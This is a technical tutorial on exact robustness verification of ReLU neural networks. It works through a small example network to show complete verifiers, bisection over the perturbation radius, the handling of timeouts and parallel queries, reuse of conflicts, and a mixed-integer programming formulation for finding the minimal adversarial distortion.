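# Computing the exact minimal adversarial distortion of a ReLU network

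## What is being computed

A small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify the image. The minimal adversarial distortion for a trained network and a given input is the distance from that input to the nearest point that the network classifies differently.

Researchers usually judge a network's robustness by attacking it, which means running a program that searches for harmful changes to an input. If the attack finds nothing, the network may be robust or the search may be weak. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that later classes of attack have often defeated defences that looked successful when published. Computing the exact minimum removes this uncertainty for the input tested, because no attack can find a smaller harmful change.

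### The classifier

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network takes the vector a from the layer before it, computes z = Wa + b, and applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), to every coordinate. Training has already set the weight matrix W and the bias vector b. A ReLU is active when its z is positive and inactive when its z is negative. The output layer, which has weights and a bias but no ReLU, produces one score f_i(x) for each class i, where x is the network's input. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

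Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) shows that a computation that depends only on the ranking of the classes can drop the softmax and compare the scores directly. Convolutions and average pooling are linear, so they need no special treatment. Max pooling can be rewritten with ReLUs using the identity max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y, as in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017). The method does not cover networks with sigmoid or tanh units.

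Exact computation is possible because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU is in one of two phases, either passing its input through or outputting zero, and once every phase is fixed, the network is a single linear function plus a constant. An activation region is a set of inputs on which every ReLU keeps the same phase. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) describes this region as a polytope enclosed by flat walls, one for each hidden unit, located where that unit's z equals zero. One forward pass is enough to obtain both the walls and the linear function inside the region.

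### The optimization problem

An adversarial example for an input x is a point x′ that the network puts in a different class. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy and colleagues altered test images imperceptibly and changed the network's predictions at will. The distance between x and x′ depends on the norm, and the literature mostly uses three. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the L1 norm as the total variation over all coordinates, the L2 norm as the Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm as the largest change to any single coordinate. If x′ differs from x by 0.1 in each of four pixels, the L1 distance is 0.4, the L2 distance 0.2 and the L-infinity distance 0.1.

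With c for the class the network predicts at x, and with m pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, the minimal adversarial distortion is the optimal value of this problem:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖ over x′

subject to f_l(x′) ≥ f_c(x′) for at least one class l ≠ c, and x′ ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The second constraint keeps x′ a valid image. For example, a pixel at 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05. Leaving the constraint out enlarges the set of candidates, which can lower the minimum but not raise it, and the resulting "closest adversarial example" may be something no camera or file format could produce. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compares three ways of keeping a gradient-based attack inside the valid range. One of them, clipping, can leave the search stuck on a flat spot. An exact method can enforce the range with two linear inequalities per pixel.

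The problem of finding the minimal adversarial distortion dates from the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Szegedy and colleagues posed it with the constraint that the perturbed input stay within the valid range, but solved it only approximately, by minimizing a weighted sum of the squared distance and a classification loss.

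Croce and colleagues measure the smallest distortion that changes the class the network predicts, whereas Tjeng and colleagues measure the smallest distortion that makes the prediction differ from the true label. The two definitions agree on every input that the network classifies correctly. On a misclassified input, the second definition gives a distortion of zero, which lowers the average over a test set.

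The problem above is untargeted, meaning that the network may predict any wrong class. A targeted version requires it to predict a specific wrong class t. Every misclassified point is assigned to some wrong class, so the untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minima. Finding it this way for a ten-class digit classifier takes nine targeted computations. Any targeted adversarial example gives an upper bound on the untargeted minimum, but a lower bound must hold for all nine targets.

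### A network small enough to solve by hand

The following network has two inputs and two ReLUs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1)

g = 3 − 3·h1 − h2

The network separates two classes, so its prediction depends only on g, the original class's score minus the other's. The starting point is (0, 0), where h1 = 0, h2 = 1 and g = 2. A point is adversarial when g ≤ 0. The inputs may take any real value, which keeps the arithmetic short.

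Two ReLUs with two phases each give four activation regions. In each region g is linear, and a few inequalities determine the nearest adversarial point in the L-infinity norm.

| h1 | h2 | Region | Margin g | Nearest adversarial point | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 − x2 ≥ −1 | 2 − x1 + x2 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 − x2 ≥ −1 | 5 − 4·x1 − 2·x2 | (5/6, 5/6) | 5/6 |
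| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 − x2 ≤ −1 | 6 − 3·x1 − 3·x2 | (1/2, 3/2) | 3/2 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 − x2 ≤ −1 | 3 | none | none |

The starting point lies in the region with h1 inactive and h2 active. In that region, g ≤ 0 requires x1 − x2 ≥ 2. If neither coordinate moves by more than r, then x1 − x2 is at most 2r, so r must be at least 1, and only (1, −1) achieves r = 1. With both ReLUs active, g ≤ 0 requires 4·x1 + 2·x2 ≥ 5. The left side is at most 6r, so r ≥ 5/6, with equality only at (5/6, 5/6). Both ReLUs are active at that point, since its coordinates sum to 5/3 and their difference is 0.

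When h1 is active and h2 is inactive, the condition g ≤ 0 becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 2, and the region itself requires x2 − x1 ≥ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 2·x2 ≥ 3, so the smallest distance is 3/2. Without the region's condition, the nearest point would be (1, 1), at distance 1, but the second ReLU is active there, so this formula for g does not apply. When both ReLUs are inactive, the margin is 3 throughout the region, so it contains no adversarial point.

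The smallest of the distances, 5/6, is the minimal adversarial distortion of the example in the L-infinity norm. In the L1 and L2 norms, both the minimal distortion and the nearest point are different.

### Ties, and the same number from the safe side

At (5/6, 5/6) the margin is zero, so the two classes tie. Croce and colleagues count a tie as adversarial, and the problem above does the same. A nearest adversarial point then exists, at distance 5/6. Tjeng and colleagues define misclassification with a strict inequality, so a wrong class must score higher than the right one. Under that definition (5/6, 5/6) is not adversarial, but (5/6 + t, 5/6 + t) has margin −6t and is adversarial for every t > 0. The minimal distortion is still 5/6, but it is now an infimum: adversarial points get arbitrarily close to that distance, and none is closest.

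Whether a tie counts as adversarial usually makes no practical difference, and linear programming works with non-strict inequalities in any case. The choice matters when the margin reaches zero without becoming negative. For a network with one input and margin g = ReLU(1 − x), starting from x = 0, the minimal distortion is 1 if ties count, but no adversarial example exists if they do not.

Much of the literature looks instead for the largest safe distance. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the radius of the largest ball around the input inside which the classification never changes, hence the name "robustness radius". *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses "critical epsilon" for the largest perturbation size at which the prediction provably stays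 correct, and lists "adversarial radius" and "maximum perturbation bound" as other names for it. In the example, every radius below 5/6 is safe, and whether 5/6 itself is safe depends on the tie rule. Bosman and colleagues point out that the largest safe distance and the smallest unsafe one are indistinguishably close in theory but differ in practice. They test radii on a grid, so the largest radius proved safe and the smallest proved unsafe are at least one grid step apart, and further apart when runs time out.

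For a single input, "maximum resilience" means the minimal adversarial distortion. But Cheng and colleagues, who use the phrase in their title, define it more broadly as the largest L1 perturbation that is safe for all inputs that the network assigns to a given class with a chosen degree of confidence. Without the confidence requirement, an input on which all classes score equally could reduce the measure for the whole class to zero.

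### How a complete verifier answers one query

Exact methods search for the minimum in different ways, but most rely on a simpler task called a decision query, which is to determine whether any adversarial example lies within a given radius r. The answer is SAT if one exists and UNSAT if the verifier has proved that none does. A complete verifier answers every such query correctly, given enough time and exact arithmetic. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a complete verifier as one that always returns either a proof or a counterexample, never "unknown".

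Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, put the query into a standard form. They add layers to the end of the network that reduce its output to one number, the margin, and then determine the sign of the margin's minimum over the allowed inputs. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) states the problem in the same way, as a search for an input x within the radius where the margin f(x) ≤ 0.

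1. Bound the input z of every ReLU over all points within radius r. If the bounds have the same sign, the ReLU is stable and its phase is known. Otherwise it is unstable.
2. Pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two cases. In the active case, add the constraint z ≥ 0 and set the output to z. In the inactive case, add z ≤ 0 and set the output to 0.
3. When no unstable ReLU remains, every constraint is linear (for the L1 and L-infinity norms), and a linear program decides whether the case contains a point with margin at most zero.
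4. If some case does, return that point as the witness and answer SAT. If every case turns out empty, answer UNSAT.

The cases together cover every allowed input, so an UNSAT answer is a proof. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, note that splitting on n ReLUs can produce 2^n linear problems, and they prove the verification problem NP-complete. Their solver, Reluplex, first tries to repair the ReLU constraints that a candidate solution violates, and splits only on a ReLU that it has to repair repeatedly.

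Branch and bound, the framework Bunel and colleagues use to unify these methods, instead saves work by checking whether it can discard a case before splitting it further. It quickly computes a lower bound on the margin in that case and, if the bound is positive, discards the case and all its subcases.

The example shows how much work this can save. At radius 0.8, the input of h1 ranges from −2.6 to 0.6 and the input of h2 from −0.6 to 2.6, so both ReLUs are unstable and there are four cases to consider. Splitting on h1 alone is enough. If h1 is inactive, then g = 3 − h2, and since h2 is at most 2.6, the margin is at least 0.4. This rules out two of the four cases without splitting on h2. If h1 is active, then x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and since neither coordinate can exceed 0.8, both must be at least 0.2. The input of h2 is therefore at least 0.4, which makes h2 stable. The margin is then 5 − 4·x1 − 2·x2,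 and its smallest value in the box is 0.2. The margin is positive whether h1 is active or inactive, so the answer is UNSAT.

At radius 0.9, the case with both ReLUs active contains (0.9, 0.9), where the margin is −0.4. The verifier returns SAT with this point as the witness and can skip the remaining cases. The witness is an adversarial example but not the closest one. The two answers show that the minimum distortion is above 0.8 and at most 0.9.

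### One-sided answers: attacks and incomplete verifiers

The most natural attack on the example follows the gradient. At (0, 0) the gradient of g is (−1, 1), so for a given L-infinity step the margin falls fastest in the direction (1, −1). After a step of size t the margin is 2 − 2t, so it reaches zero at (1, −1), at distance 1, and the search reports success. This point is valid, but it is 20% further away than the nearest such point.

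Along (t, t), the direction that leads to the true minimum, the margin stays at 2 until t = 1/2 because h1 is inactive and the changes in x1 and x2 cancel out in h2. An inactive ReLU contributes nothing to the gradient, so the large weight on h1 does not affect the search. Past t = 1/2, h1 becomes active and the margin falls as 5 − 6t, three times as fast as along the gradient's path, reaching zero at t = 5/6.

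Refining the result afterwards does not help either. If the attack moves along the decision boundary from (1, −1) in search of a closer point, the distance rises to 3/2 at the corner (3/2, −1/2), where the boundary enters the region with both ReLUs active, and only then starts to fall towards 5/6. A local search would turn back because the distance rises at first. Bunel and colleagues note that, in general, gradient descent gives no way to tell whether a stationary point is the global minimum. Carlini and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a small network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In the cases where the attack did worst, gradient descent had first moved away from the closest adversarial example for most target classes, and it settled in an inferior local minimum.

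An attack that finds an adversarial example gives an upper bound on the minimal distortion. The bound is valid because the example exists, which anyone can check by running the network, but the attack doesn't determine how much closer another one might be.

Incomplete verifiers compute a lower bound on the minimum by replacing the network with a relaxation, an easier problem with some constraints loosened. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that the relaxation that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which pushes a lower and an upper limit for each unit through the network one layer at a time. In the example, for a radius r of at least 1/2, this method gives h1 ≤ 2r − 1 and h2 ≤ 2r + 1, and hence g ≥ 5 − 8r. This proves every radius below 5/8 safe. At r = 0.8 the bound is −1.4, so the method returns "unknown" for a query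 that the complete verifier settled with one split. The bound is loose because h1 is largest at the corner (r, r) and h2 at the corner (r, −r), and interval arithmetic combines the two maxima although no single input produces both.

Croce and colleagues compute two distances from the input to get a lower bound on the minimal distortion. One is the distance to the nearest wall of the input's activation region, and the other is the distance to the decision boundary, computed as if the region's linear function held everywhere. The smaller of the two is the lower bound, and it is the exact minimum if the decision boundary is at least as close as the wall. In the example, the walls are at distance 1/2 and the extended decision boundary is at distance 1, so the lower bound is 1/2, and the true minimum lies beyond a wall.

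For the same input, the geometric argument gives 1/2, interval bounds 5/8 and the gradient attack 1, against a true value of 5/6. Similar gaps are common in trained networks. Weng and colleagues developed two algorithms for computing lower bounds: Fast-Lin, which bounds unstable ReLUs by straight lines, and Fast-Lip, which bounds how steeply the scores can change. On small networks, their results were within a factor of two to three of the exact minima and took less than one ten-thousandth of the time needed for exact computation. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact targeted minima for MNIST images and found that, in the L-infinity norm, the best certified lower bound was less than half the true value.

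Some published values are not guaranteed to be either lower or upper bounds on the minimal distortion. The CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues estimates a lower bound from gradients sampled around the input. It is feasible for very large networks, but it has no certificate and may exceed the true minimum. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier stopped by a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some queries unresolved, although a longer limit lets it resolve more of them.

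## Bisecting over the radius with repeated yes/no queries

A complete verifier decides whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius, so a short sequence of queries can find the minimal adversarial distortion to any chosen precision. On the example network, the verifier returned UNSAT at 0.8 and SAT at 0.9, so the minimum lies between those two radii. A query at 0.85 would halve that interval.

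An adversarial example within radius r of an input is also within every larger radius. As r grows, the correct answer to the query therefore changes only once, from UNSAT to SAT, at the minimal distortion. Bisection, or binary search, finds that point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

### The procedure

The search keeps a bracket [L, U], where L is the largest radius that the verifier has proved safe and U is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

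1. Run an attack. Set U to the distance of the adversarial example it finds, and set L to 0.
2. Query the verifier at the midpoint, r = (L + U)/2.
3. If the answer is UNSAT, raise L to r.
4. If the answer is SAT, keep the witness and lower U to the witness's distance from the input.
5. Repeat from step 2 until U − L is no larger than the chosen precision p. Return L, U and the adversarial example at distance U.

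Carlini and colleagues used this procedure with the Reluplex solver and p = 0.001. The procedure needs only yes/no answers and witnesses from a verifier, so it works with any verifier that can handle the network. Bosman and colleagues give this flexibility as their reason for choosing bisection over solvers that minimize the distance directly.

On the example network, the gradient attack found the point (1, −1) at distance 1, so the bracket starts as [0, 1]. For radii between 1/2 and 1, the smallest margin inside the ball is the smaller of 2 − 2r (the minimum with h1 inactive) and 5 − 6r (the minimum with h1 active). The sign of this margin determines the answer to each query.

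| Query | Radius | Smallest margin | Answer | Bracket afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | UNSAT | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | UNSAT | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.25 | SAT | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | 0.125 | UNSAT | 0.8125 to 0.875 |

After four queries the bracket is 0.0625 wide and contains the true minimum, 5/6 ≈ 0.833.

The third row assumes that the verifier returned the corner (0.875, 0.875) as its witness. But a verifier stops at the first adversarial point it finds, which may lie anywhere in the ball. Suppose it returned (0.85, 0.84), where the margin is −0.08. That point is 0.85 from the starting point, so U drops to 0.85 instead of 0.875, and the next query is at 0.8. The version of the algorithm in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) sets U to the witness's distance in this way. Measuring that distance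 takes almost no computation, and U can only get smaller.

The saving is often zero in the L-infinity norm. A solver based on the simplex method returns a corner of the feasible set, and when an image has many more pixels than the network has ReLUs, most pixels at such a corner are at one of their limits. Usually at least one of them has moved by the full r. Solving one more linear program helps and takes little compute. The witness fixes the phase of every ReLU, so this program can find the closest adversarial point in the witness's activation region. In the example, every adversarial point within 0.875 of the start has both ReLUs active, so this step returns (5/6, 5/6) whatever the witness was. The upper end is then exact after three queries, although the verifier still has to raise the lower end to meet it.

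### How many queries it takes

Each answer at least halves the bracket. If the starting width is w, the width after n queries is at most w/2^n, and the search can stop once this is no larger than p. The number of queries is therefore at most

n = log2(w / p), rounded up.

The attack that Carlini and colleagues used to set the upper end gave an average distance of 0.042 in the L-infinity norm, over the runs that finished, and 7.551 in the L1 norm, over all runs. With p = 0.001, bisection needs 6 queries for the first distance (log2(42) ≈ 5.4) and 13 for the second (log2(7,551) ≈ 12.9). The starting interval for L1 is about 180 times as wide but needs only seven more queries. Carlini and colleagues give these extra iterations as one reason why their L1 experiments took longer. An attack that halves the starting distance saves one query, and each additional decimal digit of precision adds three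 or four.

The number of queries doesn't predict running time well, because queries differ greatly in difficulty. A crude bound is often enough to prove a radius safe when it is far below the minimum. In the example, interval bounds prove 0.5 safe without splitting on any ReLU, but they fail at 0.8125, so the verifier has to split. Far above the minimum, adversarial examples are plentiful and the search can stop at the first one. Queries are hardest at radii just below or just above the minimum, and Bosman and colleagues attribute most of the unanswered queries on their more difficult networks to these radii.

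However the radii are chosen, the search can stop only once it has found an adversarial example at distance U and proved that none exists within distance L, where U − L is at most the precision p. A smaller p therefore makes the last proof harder as well as adding queries.

Someone who trusts the attack can start with a query just below the distance it found. If that distance is 0.042, an UNSAT answer at 0.041 proves that no adversarial example lies within 0.041 and ends the search after one query instead of six. But if a closer example exists, a SAT answer at 0.041 may lower the upper bound by only 0.001.

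The precision should suit the data. Image files usually store each pixel as one of 256 levels, so the smallest change to a pixel is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Bosman and colleagues used this step on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs) because they were interested only in whole-level changes. Their grid had 102 radii from 0 to 0.4, which takes at most seven queries to search if the verifier answers all of them. A precision of 0.001 is finer than such images can store, but it locates the minimum of the mathematical problem, in which pixels can take any real value.

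Some verifiers accept only one target class per query. Bisecting separately for each of the nine targets, at six queries each, would then take 54 queries to find the untargeted minimum for one digit. Bisecting for one target and then querying each of the other eight once, at the final lower end L, takes fewer queries. An UNSAT answer rules that target out. If the first target was the nearest, the total is 14 queries. A SAT answer supplies a closer adversarial example, and the bisection continues from there.

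### Starting without a successful attack

If the attack finds no adversarial example, the upper end can be set to a distance that no valid image exceeds. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, that distance is 1 in the L-infinity norm and the number of pixels in the L1 norm. A query at that radius covers every valid image, so an UNSAT result would prove that the network has no adversarial example for this input. This query also has the largest search region, the loosest bounds and the most unstable ReLUs.

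*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) instead starts with a small radius, 0.01, and doubles it until verification fails. The last radius that succeeded becomes the lower end of the bisection interval, and the first that failed becomes the upper end.

With a complete verifier on the example network, the radii 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 are UNSAT and 1.28 is SAT. These eight queries give the bracket [0.64, 1.28], and reaching a precision of 0.001 takes at most ten more. Starting from the attack's point at distance 1 would have taken ten queries in total. Most of the additional queries are easy, however, because both ReLUs are stable below a radius of 1/2, which reduces each of the first six queries to one linear problem.

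Doubling also makes it easy to set a relative precision. If at least one radius succeeded, the bracket runs from U/2 to U, and after n halvings its width is at most 1/2^n of the minimum. Ten halvings therefore locate the minimum to within 0.1%. Liu and colleagues likewise stop after a fixed number of halvings rather than at a fixed width.

### Bisection with an incomplete verifier

Liu and colleagues verify transformers (the architecture behind most language models) that classify reviews as positive or negative. They measure how far a word's numerical representation can move before the classification might change. An exact analysis of these models takes too much computation, so their verifier is incomplete.

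The same loop runs with an incomplete verifier, but its upper end U is then only a radius at which the proof failed, whereas a complete verifier lowers U only when it has found an adversarial example. Liu and colleagues therefore return only the lower end, as the largest radius they could certify.

Interval bounds on the example network show how misleading the upper end would be. They can prove safety only for radii below 0.625, so bisection from [0, 1] succeeds at 0.5, fails at 0.75 and 0.625, and succeeds at 0.5625. After ten queries the interval is less than 0.001 wide and lies just below 0.625. The true minimum is 0.208 larger, and more queries would only locate the method's limit more precisely.

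In the example, the true value is 1.33 times the certified one, and the gap is usually larger for trained networks. The survey *SoK* (2020) reports that complete verification usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times as large as even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately.

Bisection may also miss the largest radius that the incomplete verifier could have certified. The true answer changes only once as the radius grows, but an incomplete verifier's answer may change more than once. Liu and colleagues bound each unstable ReLU from below by a line of slope 0 or slope 1, depending on whether the negative or the positive part of its input range is longer. As the radius grows, that choice can flip, and the new line may give a tighter bound on the network's output. A verifier of this kind can therefore fail at one radius and succeed at a slightly larger one, but bisection never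 tests radii above a failure. The radius it returns is still a proved lower bound on the minimal distortion.

A complete verifier can use that bound as the starting value of L. In the example, this shrinks the starting bracket from [0, 1] to about [0.62, 1], which saves one or two queries out of ten. The skipped queries would have been among the fastest, so the share of running time saved is even smaller.

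### What a timeout does to the bracket

Complete verifiers often run out of time or memory before answering a query. Both ends of the bracket then stay where they were, because the query produced neither a proof nor an adversarial example.

Guessing the answer to a query that times out can produce a bracket that doesn't contain the minimum. If the third query in the example, at 0.875, times out and the program counts it as UNSAT, the lower end rises to 0.875, above the true minimum of 5/6, and the program reports a dangerous radius as safe. If the fourth query, at 0.8125, times out and the program counts it as SAT, the bracket becomes [0.75, 0.8125], which also excludes 5/6. The lower end is still correct, since only proofs have moved it, but there is no adversarial example within the upper end's radius.

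Elsaleh and colleagues' algorithm keeps searching after a timeout instead of guessing the query's answer. If the query at the midpoint times out, the algorithm tries the radius a quarter of the way up the bracket. If that also times out, it tries a quarter of the way down from the top, then an eighth of the way from each end, and so on. Queries near the ends are further from the presumed minimum and so more likely to finish. When a query finishes, its answer moves one end of the bracket, and the search returns to midpoints. The algorithm stops when a total time budget runs out.

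For an interrupted run, the following statements are proved:

- No adversarial example lies within L.
- An adversarial example exists at distance U.
- The minimal distortion lies between L and U, however wide the bracket is.

The minimum can lie anywhere in the bracket between L and U, and need not be near the midpoint. Calling U the minimum to precision p is justified only if U − L is at most p.

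Published results differ in how they handle timeouts. When a run timed out, Carlini and colleagues reported the last upper end. Bosman and colleagues record the largest radius proved safe, ignoring any unanswered queries above it. If the example run had timed out on its fourth query, the result would be 0.875 under the first convention and 0.75 under the second. An average over many inputs is therefore too high under the first convention and too low under the second, and the error grows with the number of timeouts.

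Bosman and colleagues also measure the effect of missing answers using the verification gap, which is the distance from the largest radius proved safe to the smallest radius at which an adversarial example is found. If the verifier proves 0.003 safe, gives no answer at 0.005 and 0.007, and finds an adversarial example at 0.009, the gap is 0.006. The smallest possible gap on this grid is 0.002, the step size.

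For twelve conventionally trained MNIST networks, unanswered queries widened the gap for only 61 of 2,301 image-network pairs. They were a bigger problem on harder networks. The least robust of the twelve had an average gap of 0.002 on test images, and unanswered queries fell inside the bracket for 5% of them. After adversarial training (training on attacked images), that share rose to between 31% and 35%. For a convolutional MNIST network trained against perturbations of up to 0.3, every test image had at least one unanswered query inside its bracket, and the average gap was 0.036, or eighteen grid steps. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, every query went unanswered for between 30% and 62% of the images, depending on the training method.

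An average gap of 0.036 is too wide for many comparisons. If two networks' average lower bounds differ by 0.02, their true averages could easily be in the opposite order.

### Running several radii at once

Ordinary bisection cannot set the next radius until the current query ends, so a query that reaches a one-hour time limit delays every later query by an hour and may not help narrow the bracket. Bosman and colleagues reduce this delay with k-binary search, adapted from work by Cicalese and colleagues on searching with late and missing answers. The method runs k queries simultaneously, at radii that divide the bracket into k + 1 equal parts.

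UNSAT at one radius implies UNSAT at every smaller radius, and SAT implies SAT at every larger one, so the program cancels any running queries whose answers it can now infer. If the other queries remain unsettled, the freed processor tests a new radius inside the updated bracket while they continue.

With k = 2, the example search begins with queries at 1/3 and 2/3. The query at 2/3 returns UNSAT, so the search cancels the query at 1/3 if it is still running, and the bracket becomes [2/3, 1]. The next two queries return UNSAT at 7/9 and SAT at 8/9. Two rounds have cut the bracket to a width of 1/9 with up to four queries, whereas two rounds of ordinary bisection use two queries and leave a width of 1/4.

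Bosman and colleagues tested the method on twelve networks. For each network, they used whichever of the first 100 MNIST training images it classified correctly, which gave 1,147 combinations of image and network. The candidate radii were 200 values from 0.001 to 0.399 in the L-infinity norm. Each query ran on its own processor core with a one-hour limit. Averages in the table are per combination, and the last two columns count failed queries over the whole experiment.

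| k | Average queries | Average CPU time (s) | Average wall-clock time (s) | Queries timed out | Queries out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.68 | 10,162 | 9,781 | 119 | 5,643 |
| 2 | 11.78 | 12,750 | 6,717 | 191 | 131 |
| 4 | 18.33 | 19,582 | 5,574 | 1,228 | 140 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 27,234 | 4,433 | 1,677 | 86 |
| 16 | 22.46 | 15,657 | 5,878 | 217 | 205 |

All five settings of k eventually reached the same lower bounds, so the choice of k affected only the wait and the processor time. Raising k from one query at a time to eight cut the average wait from 2.7 hours to 1.2 hours but multiplied the processor time by 2.7. Much of the extra processor time went into queries that the program later cancelled. At k = 8, it cancelled 15,949 of 32,646 queries, nearly half.

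Of the 107,495 queries in the experiment, 3,432 timed out and 6,205 ran out of memory, an average of 1.68 missing answers per search. These failures explain why searches needed more queries than the theoretical limits. With k = 1, searching 200 radii takes at most eight queries if all of them return answers, but the average was 12.68 and the worst case was 74. The theory of Cicalese and colleagues allows for at most one missing answer, and the measured averages also exceeded its limits of 11 queries for k = 2 and 17 for k = 4.

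The figures for k = 1 and k = 16 should be read with some caution. Bosman and colleagues attribute the slowdown at k = 16 to memory limits, because running more queries at once leaves less memory for each. Yet 91% of all out-of-memory errors occurred at k = 1, where each query had the most memory. Something other than the number of parallel queries seems to have affected those runs. With fewer failures, ordinary bisection (k = 1) would probably have needed fewer queries than the table shows.

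Based on the table, k = 8 is the best choice for a single input when processors are idle. With hundreds of inputs, it is probably better to use those processors to run ordinary bisection (k = 1) on many inputs at once, since it used the least processor time per input.

The method also depends on stopping queries before they finish. Bosman and colleagues could not do this reliably after they switched to a GPU-based verifier, so they went back to running one query at a time for their larger networks.

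### Reusing what earlier queries proved

Successive queries in a bisection differ only in the radius, but most verifiers start each one from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues save conflicts from earlier queries. A conflict is a combination of ReLU phases that the verifier has proved no adversarial example within that query's radius can have.

The third query of the example run, at radius 0.875, can produce a conflict. As at radius 0.8, bounding h2 is enough to rule out the case with h1 inactive, where the margin is at least 0.25. The verifier records "h1 inactive" as a conflict, then finds its witness in the case with h1 active.

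The fourth query, at radius 0.8125, reuses the earlier conflict to fix h1 as active from the start. This forces h2 to be active too, as it did at radius 0.8. Only one linear problem remains, and its smallest margin is 0.125, so the query is UNSAT without any splits.

A conflict found at one radius also holds at every smaller radius. If the smaller ball contained an adversarial example with the forbidden phases, that point would also lie in the larger ball, contradicting the original proof. Elsaleh and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the new query may also narrow the set of outputs that count as wrong. A conflict from an untargeted query therefore also holds for a query about one target class at the same or a smaller radius.

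Conflicts proved at one radius may not hold at a larger one, because the larger ball contains points that the earlier proof didn't cover. At radius 0.75, the verifier proves that no adversarial example has h1 inactive and that none has h1 active. If a program reused both conflicts at 0.875, it would have no cases left to examine and would answer UNSAT, although (0.875, 0.875) is adversarial. The lower end of the search interval would then rise above the true minimum. Because bisection moves both up and down, the program must compare radii before it reuses a conflict. Elsaleh and colleagues let each query inherit conflicts only from earlier queries at larger radii.

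This rule limits how much bisection can gain from reusing conflicts. After an UNSAT answer at radius r, every later query is at a radius above r, so none can reuse the conflicts from that proof. Only queries that end in SAT or time out leave reusable conflicts. A SAT query stops at its first witness, so it records conflicts only for the cases it refuted before then. If the verifier in the example had tried "h1 active" first, it would have found its witness immediately and recorded no conflicts for later queries.

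Elsaleh and colleagues applied the conflicts by adding a Boolean satisfiability solver, a program that reasons about true-or-false constraints, to the neural network verifier Marabou. Whenever bound propagation fails to settle a case, the verifier passes the phases fixed so far to this solver. If they include a known conflict, the verifier drops the case. If they include all but one phase of a conflict, the remaining ReLU must be in the opposite phase to the one in the conflict, and the verifier adds this as a new linear constraint. For example, given the conflict "h1 active and h2 inactive", once the verifier assumes that h1 is active, it can infer that h2 is active too.

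They tested the method on 1,000 MNIST test images and a fully connected network from the annual competition for neural network verifiers, with a precision of 0.001. Reusing conflicts cut the average solving time per image by 26%, from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and raised the number of images solved to that precision within the time limit from 160 to 185. On average, the solver recorded 107.4 conflicts per search and used inherited conflicts 8.2 times to close a case or fix a phase.

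Even with these savings, the search did not find the minimum to the required precision for 815 of the 1,000 images. Elsaleh and colleagues obtained a larger speedup, from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, on a spacecraft-docking problem in which the verifier repeatedly splits the input region in two. There, each new region lies inside the one it was split from, so every conflict from the larger region remains valid.

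Shorter conflicts might help further. The current program records every phase that the verifier had fixed when it refuted a case, including phases unnecessary for the proof. Removing these would let the conflict rule out more cases, but finding them takes additional computation, and Elsaleh and colleagues leave that to future work.

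## Minimizing the distance directly with a mixed-integer program

Bisection finds the minimal adversarial distortion through a series of yes/no queries. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can find it in one search because it minimizes the distance directly. An MILP has a linear objective and linear constraints, and some of its variables must be integers. For a ReLU network, these integer variables indicate which ReLUs are active. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi can solve MILPs, so the user mainly has to write the network as constraints and compute good bounds for them.

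### The program

Let x be the original input, x′ the perturbed one, c the original class and t the target class. Write h for the outputs of a layer, with h = x′ at the input layer. In the L-infinity norm, the program is:

minimize r

subject to

- −r ≤ x′_j − x_j ≤ r and 0 ≤ x′_j ≤ 1, for every pixel j
- z = W·h + b for every layer, where h comes from the layer before
- h = z for every stably active ReLU, and h = 0 for every stably inactive one
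- h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s and h ≤ z − l·(1 − s), with s equal to 0 or 1, for every unstable ReLU
- f_t(x′) ≥ f_c(x′)

The distance variable r must be at least as large as every pixel's change, so minimizing r makes it equal to the largest change. The L1 norm requires a different linear objective and the L2 norm a quadratic one, but neither requires extra binary variables. The input z of each unstable ReLU satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u, where l is negative and u is positive. The binary variable s is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive.

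Tjeng and colleagues prove that the four inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly by checking both values of s.

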